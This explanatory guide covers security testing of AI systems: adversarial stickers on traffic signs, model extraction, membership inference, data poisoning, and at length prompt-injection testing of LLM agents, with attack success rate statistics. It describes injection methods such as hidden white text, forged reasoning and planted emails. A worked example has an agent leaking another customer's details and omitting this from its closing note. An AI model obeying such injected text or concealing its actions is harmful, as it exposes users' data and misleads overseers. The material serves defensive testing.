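Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks could hide traffic signs from cars on the market. They used four car models from 2023 and 2024. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed stickers to fool two public detection models instead, using three published methods. They put the stickers on STOP signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Not every car could read both signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detection model. The researchers tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph across an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

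The cars recognised the unaltered signs on every run. The attack failed all three times in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked all three times in the other two. Both successes hid a STOP sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. However, with only three runs per combination, an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing all three times.

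Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory is a major reason for the failed attacks. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second and kept it in memory until they had driven past its location, even if the sign had been gone for a minute. To fool such a car, a sticker has to hide the sign throughout the approach. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car that the stickers fooled had it and the one car without it resisted every attack. The substitute models may have been too different from the cars' own.

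Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign, since one mistaken detection may be enough. Ma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier test, tried this on two commercial systems with pictures designed to pass for street art or advertising. They drove past each arrangement ten times on a sunny afternoon, and the cars displayed the false sign 97% of the time. In separate outdoor tests on public detection models, false STOP signs succeeded 85.4% of the time in sunshine and 47.8% at night, while false speed limit signs worked almost as well at night as in sunshine.

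A wrong detection also has to last long enough to change what the car does. In a driving simulator, the false STOP sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while the older attacks never did. Ma and colleagues say the older attacks failed mainly because the car recognised their patterns only when it was too close to react.

### Extraction, membership inference and poisoning

A tester checks for model extraction by training a copy on the model's answers, which requires only an ordinary user's access. The linear detector with 100 features is an extreme case. If it turned its score into a probability by a known formula and returned the exact figure, each answer would give one equation in 101 unknowns (the 100 weights and the threshold), so about a hundred well-chosen queries would reveal the entire model. Copying a neural network usually takes far more queries, and the copy is only approximate.

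The tester then compares the copy with the original on new inputs. Raw agreement can be misleading, because a copy that approves every payment will agree 97% of the time with a fraud detector that flags 3% of them. The tester learns more by checking how many of the original's flagged payments the copy also flags, and whether inputs that evade the copy also evade the original. The tester reports a finding if an attacker could build a harmful copy before the system cut them off.

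For membership inference, the tester needs query access and two sets of records, one from the training data and one of similar records from outside it. Models tend to have lower loss on examples they were trained on, so the simplest attack labels the records with the lowest loss as training data. Suppose each set has 1,000 records, and the attack labels 101 records as training data, 100 of them correctly. Its accuracy over all 2,000 records is only 55%, barely better than chance, yet it has exposed 100 people with near certainty. Testers should therefore report how many training records an attack can identify while making very few false identifications. The two sets also need to match in other respects. If all the training records are from 2024 and all the others are from 2025, the attack may only be distinguishing the years.

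A poisoning test requires a copy of the training process and a realistic way to add data to it. For example, a thief might make many suspicious-looking payments between their own accounts, all for amounts ending in 37 pence, and never dispute them, so the company would record them as honest. The tester adds such records to the training data, trains a copy of the model on it and checks whether that copy approves frauds that end in 37 pence. They also train copies without the planted records, and repeat both versions several times because training results vary. The tester reports a finding if the thief could realistically plant enough records to create the weakness. The company's usual accuracy check could easily miss the weakness, since only about one payment in a hundred would end in 37 pence.

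Finding out whether someone has already poisoned a model is a separate job. Harguess and Ward recommend scanning the training data for anomalies and checking whether the owner has signed or hashed the model file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so it can reveal later tampering but can't show that the training data was already bad.

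## How are language-model applications and agents attacked in a test?

A thief may need a substitute model or thousands of queries to fool the payments company's fraud detector, but may only need to write a persuasive complaint to fool its dispute assistant. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on the operations of Microsoft's AI red team since 2021. The team found that simple, hand-written attacks often work as well as gradient methods, and sometimes better, though gradient methods take a lot of computing.

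Hand-written attacks work because a language model reads instructions and outside text as a single sequence. Markers can show where each part begins and where it came from, and training can teach the model to give the developer's instructions priority. But nothing outside the model enforces that priority, so an attacker can imitate a marker or invent a plausible reason for an exception.

When the Microsoft team tested Phi-3, a family of small language models, the larger models were generally better at following users' instructions. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that this skill makes models more useful but may also make them easier to jailbreak, which means getting them to ignore their safety rules.

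### The prompt-injection test, step by step

The OWASP AI Exchange has testers begin with a collection of known attacks, from a public repository or a testing tool. The collection should cover the main classes, such as text that claims to cancel earlier instructions, text that impersonates someone with authority, encoded instructions and text that people can't see. Testers set aside attacks whose success wouldn't matter to the owner, but keep them in case that changes. They can also skip attacks whose instructions the model is unable to follow. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of instructions in base64, an encoding that turns text into apparently random letters and digits. A large model may decode and follow them, but a small one can't decode them.

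Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, sorted the attacks from a public competition into 27 strategies. The most successful strategy, which worked 4.3% of the time, was to plant text that reads like the model's private reasoning and concludes that the harmful action is correct. Telling the agent to stop checking for safety worked 4.1% of the time, and promising rewards or threatening punishment worked 4.0% of the time. These differences are too small to help a tester much, particularly since the average attempt combined about four strategies. Most models in the competition also ran with reasoning switched off, so forged reasoning may work differently on models that reason before they act.

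The testers next tailor their attacks to the application. A stock attack that makes a chatbot swear reveals little about whether the dispute assistant will pay a false claim. Microsoft's team starts with the harm an attacker could do, then looks for ways the attacker might cause it. For the dispute assistant, the testers might try to obtain an invalid refund or another customer's payment history.

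Testers then pair each attack with a way to detect success, so that they can automate as much of the test as possible. In one of the OWASP AI Exchange's examples, the attack is a request for John's phone number, and the detector looks for any series of digits. This crude check would also flag an order number and would miss a phone number spelled out in words. When an attack is meant to trigger an action, checking whether the action happened is more reliable than searching the model's reply for signs of it. Some harmful replies fit no pattern, so another model or a person has to judge them, and either can be wrong.

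Attacks should reach the model by the same route as a real attacker's text. Testers send them to the whole application rather than to the model alone, so that the test includes any filters. For indirect injection, they put the text in a web page, a file or a tool's output and let the application fetch it. A team that tests only through the chat window will probably underestimate the danger. In the competition behind *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), attempts to make agents breach confidentiality succeeded 29.8% of the time when the text arrived indirectly and 7.8% when the attacker addressed the agent directly. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in a newer model.

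Testers also vary each attack with synonyms, encodings or different formatting, in case a filter recognises only the original wording. This is an evasion test of the filter. The OWASP AI Exchange sees little value in resisting only some of the variations, because tools for generating more are easy to get, so this resistance mainly stops people who are playing around. The testers then run all the attacks, including the variations, several times with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live system.

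Finally, the testers judge the harm. A successful attack doesn't always mean that the system fails the test. If a customer tricks a shop's chatbot into quoting an absurd price, the damage depends on whether the quote is legally binding. Testers weigh the severity of an attack against its likelihood. They assume that attackers already know every attack in the collection, so anyone who can type to the system can try them all. For indirect injection, the likelihood depends on whether an attacker can get text into the data source unnoticed. The owner may accept the risk if the attack sets off an alert and staff can respond in time, but shouldn't dismiss a severe outcome only because it was rare in the test. The test should also include ordinary requests, as it should for predictive models. The owner should repeat the whole test before deployment and regularly afterwards, as new attacks appear.

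### The four layers of an agent

A successful prompt injection makes a chatbot produce bad text, but it may also lead an agent to take several actions, store the attacker's text in its memory and pass that text to other agents. The OWASP AI Exchange divides the penetration test of an agent into four layers.

The prompt-injection test covers the model-reasoning layer, but testing an agent also requires long conversations. A model that refuses a request at first may agree by the tenth message if the attacker reframes the request a little each time. An attack can also outlast a conversation if the agent saves planted text and reads it again in a later session. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from a separate project, includes persistence as one of its eight phases.

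In the tool-execution layer, testers look for calls that the agent should not be able to make, or permitted calls with altered details. For example, the dispute assistant is allowed to issue refunds, but should not be able to refund more than the customer paid. The infrastructure layer includes gateways, passwords, encryption keys and logs. Testers check whether an agent under attack can alter or suppress the logs, because investigators would rely on them afterwards.

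Messages between agents need testing when one agent acts on what another reports. For example, if a separate agent checks disputes for fraud, an attacker might forge a message from that agent approving the claim. Testers try to change such messages, fake their sender, and use a compromised junior agent to influence the agent that assigns its work.

The people who approve an agent's actions are also part of the system. A reviewer who checks the first request of the day carefully may approve the hundredth, or one marked urgent, with little scrutiny. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing for this.

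### Why testers call the tools directly

Testers could check the refund limit by trying to persuade the assistant to exceed it. If the assistant refuses, they still don't know whether the refund service would have blocked the request. An attack that only rarely gets past the model could also easily fail in every trial. Testers can find out whether the service enforces the limit with one call, by sending it an excessive refund request directly with the assistant's credentials.

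A limit that exists only in the assistant's instructions will fail this test, because the service never receives those instructions. The OWASP AI Exchange does not count such limits as enforced against injection.

The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. The trade publication SC Media recommends testing whether hostile text can make a model use connected tools outside their intended scope, and whether the model enforces access rights. The first test is useful, but passing the second is not enough, because access rights need to hold even when the model has been fooled. The tools' servers therefore have to enforce them.

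### Testing document retrieval

The OWASP AI Exchange tests document retrieval separately, because many of its faults have nothing to do with the model.

Ingestion is the route by which documents enter the collection that the assistant searches. Testers plant a document as an attacker could, for example by editing a wiki page or uploading a file to a shared drive. They confirm that a search can find the document before they check whether the model obeys it, because otherwise a failed attack might mean only that the system never loaded the document. They also try documents that rank low in the search results, because the system may still pass them to the model. The software that opens PDF and office files also needs testing for ordinary software flaws.

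The next part is the index, which stores the documents in searchable form. Testers check who can write to it, and whether a document deleted or restricted at the source also disappears from the index and any saved search results. Many indexes store each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Someone who steals these numbers may be able to reconstruct some of the text, so testers try that too.

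To test access rights, testers bypass the model and search the index with different users' credentials. The system fails the test if a junior employee's search returns a passage from the directors' files, even if the model would not have repeated it.

During prompt assembly, the application inserts the passages into the prompt. Testers check whether it labels them as outside material and whether a forged author, date or source makes the system trust a passage more. The last part is the output. If a browser displays the reply, a link or image in it can do harm that it would not do as plain text.

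### A planted ticket, from scope to repair

Suppose the payments company also has a support agent that reads tickets from a public web form, looks up customers' accounts and replies by email. The testers assume the attacker is an outsider who can submit tickets but has no password and can't see the agent's instructions. The operational objective is that the agent must never send a customer's account details to anyone else. The testers use a copy of the system with invented customers, and all outgoing email goes to mailboxes they control.

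The test begins with an ordinary ticket about a delayed transfer. In all 100 runs, the agent looks up the right account and replies to the right person.

The testers then add a paragraph to the ticket in white text on a white background. It is written to look like a note from the company's auditors, with a request to send another customer's details to an outside address. The testers submit the ticket through the web form so that it goes through the same cleaning and filtering as any other. Their detector raises an alarm if the agent opens an account that doesn't belong to the ticket's author and then makes any call that sends data out. They adapted the attack from an OWASP AI Exchange example in which a ticket contains a hidden request for a database password.

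In 6 of 100 runs, the log shows the agent opening the second customer's account and then emailing the account details to the outside address. The emails arrive in the testers' mailbox. In its closing note on the ticket, the agent mentions only the delayed transfer, so the support staff would have no reason to look further.

The testers now leave out the model and send the same request directly to the email service with the agent's credentials. The service accepts it every time, so in the other 94 runs only the model's judgement protected the customer.

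An outsider can reportedly obtain another customer's details by submitting a ticket. Each attempt has a 6% chance of success, and there is no limit on the number of tickets. Under the scheme by Allahbakhsh and colleagues, this is a confirmed penetration.

Removing white text would stop this ticket, but not the same request written in black text. Firmer instructions to the model might reduce the 6%, but the email service would still accept the request. The company therefore changes the permissions. The surrounding software, not the model, now specifies to the account service which ticket is open, and the service returns only that customer's account. The email service takes the recipient's address from the customer's record and ignores any address the model supplies.

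In the retest, direct requests for other accounts or addresses fail every time. The planted ticket still makes the agent attempt the forbidden lookup in 5 of 100 runs, but the account service blocks it. Ordinary tickets work as before. The testers also check whether any of the agent's tools can change a customer's registered email address, because an attacker could use such a tool to get around the repair.

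### What testers have found in real products

By October 2024, Microsoft's team had tested more than 100 products in more than 80 operations. Many of its attacks combined several weaknesses. In one operation, the testers used prompts in a language with little training data to find the names of a system's internal functions. They then used indirect injection to make the system write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. In another operation, a model that accepted images usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on a picture.

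Ordinary software flaws also mattered, though Bullwinkel and colleagues don't count how often. One of their five case studies concerns a video-processing service that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. Without fooling a model, an attacker could upload a specially made file that caused the service to send requests to internal machines outsiders couldn't reach. The owners updated FFmpeg and ran it in an isolated environment without network access. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite an eavesdropping flaw in GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot that let an attacker reconstruct encrypted replies from the lengths of the pieces of text the model sent. Fixing it required changing how the products transmitted their replies.

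The team illustrates indirect injection with a hypothetical assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant adds a malicious link to its summary. Five months after the paper appeared, Aim Security disclosed a real flaw of this kind, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could email an employee instructions for Copilot, worded as if for a human reader so that they got past Microsoft's injection filter. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it would retrieve the email along with internal data and put confidential text into the web address of an image. The attempt to load the image would send that text to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

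### Public competitions

Competitions let many more people attack the same systems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every behaviour the attackers tried to produce.

The newer competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe dealt only with indirect injection. The security company Gray Swan ran it, with support from the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attack attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of them (about 3.2%) succeeded. In one scenario, an agent sorts a user's email, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing message. The attacker tries to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out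 of its summary.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of this, so the success rates are lower than they would be for the action alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate, at 8.5%. It took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions for the reply. The payments company would lose its money whether or not the assistant mentioned the refund, so the 16% figure is more relevant to it.

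Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, but participants succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools through text (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). The coding scenarios used conversations from real coding tools, which Dziemian and colleagues suggest may have looked more like the models' safety training.

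Unlike most real attackers, participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to cause. But they could not adapt over several turns as the agent responded. The researchers treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single turn, not as an estimate of how often agents fail in actual use.

They also tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on the other models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester whose attacks come from old or weak models could therefore get a reassuring result that is weak evidence of security.

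Attacks that had succeeded against the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time, which is often enough to be useful to an attacker. This contrasts with SC Media's statement that the randomness of AI models makes it impossible to develop reproducible exploits by standard methods.

### Results for the models of 2026

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test with 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

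In OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, compared with 96.23% for the earlier model. The failure rate fell about eighteenfold, while in the Gray Swan test it fell about threefold. The two tests measure different things, since the internal test counts single queries and the Gray Swan test counts any success within 15 attempts. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, the automated attacker used in that internal test, so the Gray Swan result is probably a better guide to attacks the model wasn't trained on.

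Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 also uses a Gray Swan benchmark. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the card's attack success rates within 15 attempts: 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's figure for Sol was 27.0%, so the two companies' tests must have differed, and Astra's 8.5% is not comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%. Schneier concludes that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

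The results also depend on what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Five months later, Opus 5 did far better in a browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* cites an attack success rate of zero across 129 test scenarios in Anthropic's own software.

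A company that connects such a model to its own tools can't assume the same result, because its tools, data and permissions will be different. After a challenge in which 6,000 injection attempts failed, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that the way developers train their models seems to make these attacks much harder. He still advised against any live system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage, since a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

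## How far can the results of a test be trusted?

In the payments company's test, the planted ticket worked in 6 of 100 runs. A repeat of the same test could easily give 3 or 10, because each run depends partly on chance. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 2% to 13%. More runs would narrow that range, but they wouldn't show how vulnerable the agent is to outsiders in general, because the result also depends on which attacks the testers tried, how long they worked on them and how they decided what counted as a success.

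### What to report with an attack success rate

An attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, and both numbers depend on choices the testers make. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted only about a quarter of their attempts, so the overall success rate was 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission.

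Results also depend on the model version, its settings, its tools and any filters. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the competition's highest success rate, was one of three models that ran with reasoning switched on, so the ranking doesn't compare it with most of the others on equal terms.

A report should also describe who the attackers were, what they could see, and how much time and how many attempts they had. Participants in the competition chose their own targets, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. The organisers hid the models' names and randomised their order, which probably helped to spread participants' effort across the models. Most models were attacked by between 130 and 160 people each.

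Finally, readers need to know about the evaluator, which is the rule, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. In 39 of the competition's 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model also scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, with a pass mark of 7. The organisers based that mark on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. A different mark would have given different success rates for the same attacks.

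### How repeated attempts change the rate

Suppose an attack works 5% of the time and the attacker can try it 25 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^25, or about 28%. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.95^25 ≈ 72%

If an attack has a fixed probability p of succeeding on each attempt, the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. This formula can mislead if p is an average over different scenarios. Suppose a test has 20 scenarios and an average success rate of 5%. If the attack has a 5% chance in every scenario, 25 attempts at each will break about 72% of them. If it always works in one scenario and never in the other 19, 25 attempts at each will break 5% of them, the same as a single attempt.

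Real results can fall between these extremes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reported an example in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). Its staff tested agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, in AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated work environments. They tried to hijack the agents into performing five tasks, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attack had had a 57% chance per attempt, 25 attempts would almost always have produced at least one success. Some attacks must therefore have had little or no chance of working, however often the testers repeated them.

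The average also combined tasks of very different severity. Stealing the files had a low success rate, but CAISI warns against dismissing it because it would do so much damage. Downloading and running a malicious program was serious and often succeeded.

### When can two rates be compared?

People often use success rates to claim that one model is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that the evidence often doesn't support such claims. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, testers have to state which responses count as undesirable, what range of attack goals they are interested in, and what resources and information the attacker has.

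Comparing two rates is meaningful if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which the researchers call conceptual coherence, and each rate accurately measures its own probability, which they call measurement validity. They illustrate coherence with a medical trial. Nobody would accept a comparison between two-year survival on a new drug and three-year survival on an old one, however many patients took part.

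Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a published comparison of two ways to make Llama 2 13B, a chat model from 2023, comply with harmful requests. The new method, which varied the settings that control how the model chooses its words, had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for the older method, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request. But the new method generated 392 responses to each request, eight at each of 49 settings, and used the most promising one, while the older method generated only one. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so we can't tell from the two rates which method is better.

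The team then tried repeating requests without any attack method. They sent Llama 2 7B 160 plain requests from another study, 50 times each, with its word choices set to be highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. In the original study, the best of 17 attack methods had scored 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. They still suggest that anyone who proposes a new attack that uses many attempts should first show that it beats sending the plain request equally often.

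Those 160 requests also illustrate a failure of validity. They were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. They considered seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A high success rate on such requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

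### How the evaluator's mistakes distort the rate

An evaluator can miss real successes and can wrongly flag failures. Suppose it catches 90% of real successes, wrongly flags 8% of failures and reports a success rate of 10%. If a is the true rate, then

0.10 = 0.90a + 0.08(1 − a)

which gives a = 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4%. In 1,000 attempts there would be about 24 real successes. The evaluator would catch 22 of them and add 78 false ones, so more than three-quarters of the reported successes would be wrong.

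This correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If the evaluator wrongly counted 10% of failures as successes instead of 8%, the same reported rate could occur with no real successes.

An evaluator's overall accuracy isn't enough to compare test results fairly. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the evaluator is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the evaluator's errors are mostly missed successes on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second. They recommend that testers report the evaluator's error rates separately for each system and each attack method.

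Repeated attempts make false alarms much more damaging. Suppose no attack ever works, but the evaluator wrongly marks 8% of failed attempts as successes, independently each time. A test that counts any success within 25 attempts would then show an attack success rate of about 88%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes this problem in tests of whether language models give harmful answers. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four models and compared them with the verdicts of four language-model judges. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. False alarms especially inflated the apparent success of an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. People labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, and they agreed with that judge on 1,437 of them, or 22%. The sample therefore contains many responses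 that are easy to misjudge, so the four judges would probably do better on ordinary ones. The sample also can't be used to measure how many harmful responses the first judge missed.

Automated scanners send large collections of attacks to a model and depend heavily on evaluators to judge which attacks succeeded. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined Garak, a widely used open-source scanner. They ran 25 of its attack categories against three models, with up to 100 prompts per category, and repeated each scan three times, which produced about 23,000 pairs of prompts and responses. They had the same pairs labelled by Garak's default evaluator, which mostly looks for fixed words and patterns, and by the language model Grok 4.1, which was given general instructions for recognising a successful attack. Any difference in the success rate therefore had to come from the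 evaluators.

The two evaluators disagreed about more than 5% of the pairs in 22 of the 25 categories, and about more than half of the pairs in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across the categories.

Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a referee to estimate which evaluator was right. Across the 22 unstable categories, Garak's evaluators agreed with the referee 72% of the time and Grok agreed 89% of the time, although Garak's did better in four categories. These figures are only approximate accuracies, because the referee matched human labels on 93% of a sample of 200 responses, and those labels all came from the paper's first author.

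The researchers also calculated that success rates could be up to 33 percentage points higher or lower depending on the evaluator. This margin is the share of labels on which Grok and the referee disagreed. It is a worst case, since the rate would move that far only if all the disagreements were in the same direction.

A better evaluator does not have to cost much. Agreement with the referee rose from 72% to 81.9% when Grok was used only in the few categories where it helped most, which added 15 cents per scan. Using Grok in every category cost $5.25.

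### Why fixed attacks overstate security

CAISI's experiments also showed how much a result can depend on the age of the attacks. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo hijacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in one simulated environment, and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which the testers had not designed them for.

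The model was the same in both measurements. The 11% came from attacks that people had already written, which developers can train a model to recognise. Real attackers can study the new model, drop the attacks that fail and develop the ones that nearly work. An attack designed or adjusted against a particular defence is called an adaptive attack. A fixed collection of attacks isn't adjusted to the defence, so its success rate is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

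Newer models and defences show the same gap. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences that consist of extra training, including its own, also called PIPETTE. It used five fixed attacks and an adaptive search, in which one language model rewrote the injection up to 248 times while another scored how close each version came to succeeding.

| Model | Defence | Success rate, fixed attacks | Success rate, adaptive search |
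|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | None | 17.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | SecOPD | 0.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | PIPETTE | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Developer's own training | 47.3% | 92.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | PIPETTE | 2.2% | 10.0% |

The two columns measure different things. The fixed attacks had one attempt at each of 420 combinations of user task and attack goal. In the adaptive search, the researchers counted a combination as broken if any of up to 248 attempts succeeded, and they used 40 combinations on which fixed attacks had already worked against a smaller undefended model. The extra attempts and harder cases therefore explain part of the gap. But the fixed attacks showed no difference between SecOPD and PIPETTE that would help a company choose between them, while the adaptive search broke 12 of the 40 combinations with SecOPD and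 2 with PIPETTE. The attacking model was small, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger attack budget might have broken more.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions partly because people can look for new attacks on models that already resist known ones. Results still go out of date as models and attacks change. Gray Swan held its indirect-injection competition six times between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection.

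### Many attacks, or one attack many times?

A large collection of attacks may contain little variety. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, suggests that when a vendor says it tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks, buyers should ask how many were really the same attack. The article reports another experiment by He and colleagues, on using successful attacks as training material.

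He and colleagues ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies on 40 other tasks with three attacks not used in training. The most effective attack against each copy succeeded on 19 of the 40 tasks for the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, and on 11 for the other copy.

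He and colleagues suspect that the tools kept reusing a few tricks. Both tools encourage variety, but only in the wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already found that their tool could achieve this by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. To study variety in technique, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each injection worked, then reduced the descriptions to 32 recurring techniques. They repeated this as each collection grew and checked how well the techniques explained a separate set of attacks. The scores soon stopped rising, which suggests that the later injections added few new techniques. Nobody has checked the model that assigned these scores against human judgement.

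The evidence that the larger collection made agents easier to hijack is fairly weak. In four comparisons by He and colleagues, covering two models and two training methods, the larger collection gave the worse result three times. Two of those three gaps were only one or two tasks out of 40, and the fourth comparison went the other way by one task. The largest gap, 19 tasks against 11, falls slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance if the two results are treated as independent samples.

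A larger collection isn't harmful in itself, either. The attack tool built by He and colleagues earns an extra reward when a successful injection uses a new technique. It collected 8,299 injections from Qwen3-4B, more than either of the other two tools, and the copy of the model trained on them by the same method fell for only 8 of the 40 tasks. This fits the idea that variety matters more than quantity, but the tools also differed in other ways, and the researchers don't claim to have established the cause.

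When testers calculate how precise their results are, they shouldn't count a hundred rewordings of one trick as a hundred independent trials, because a model that has learned to recognise the trick may resist them all. They should report how many distinct techniques they tried as well as how many attempts they made.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent has stopped doing its job. He et al. trained Llama 3.1 8B on RL-Hammer's collection to imitate recorded safe actions. The strongest of the three attacks succeeded on 15% of the selected tasks, but the share of ordinary tasks the model completed without any attack dropped from 40% to 15%. Testers need to report the attack success rate alongside the agent's performance on ordinary tasks, because an agent that abandons every task can't be hijacked.

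### What a clean result shows

If none of 100 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this upper limit when none succeeds, so testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to bring it down to 0.1%. If the evaluator catches only 90% of real successes, the limit after 100 attempts with no detected success rises to about 3.3%.

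A 3% chance of success per attempt can be a serious risk. An attacker who can try 25 times at that rate has about a 53% chance of succeeding at least once.

The limit also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, against the same version and configuration. Repeating AgentDojo's old attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have measured the 11% more precisely, but would not have revealed the 81%. There is also no obvious point at which testers can stop searching. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

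One confirmed success shows that a flaw exists, whatever the success rate, so Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply their argument to red teaming that only looks for examples of flaws.

Clean results are more informative when ordinary code enforces the limit, as in the payments company's repaired email service. Testers can read the rule and look for ways round it, and rewording the ticket won't change the rule. When the limit depends on the agent refusing, testers have no such rule to inspect, even after 100 refusals. If a 3% chance per attempt would be unacceptable, the company needs either far more testing or a limit outside the model.

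## Which tools and published methods exist, and what do they leave untested?

Testers can use free software to carry out many of the attacks described so far. The OWASP AI Exchange reviews ten open-source tools, five for predictive models and five for language models, and leaves out commercial products. The review dates from September 2024, and its popularity figures are from the same year, so they can't show which tools people prefer now. The figures count the "stars" that users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to projects they like. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox had about 4,900, promptfoo 4,300, TextAttack 3,700, garak 3,500, Foolbox 2,800, PyRIT 2,000 and Armory 176.

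### Tools for predictive models

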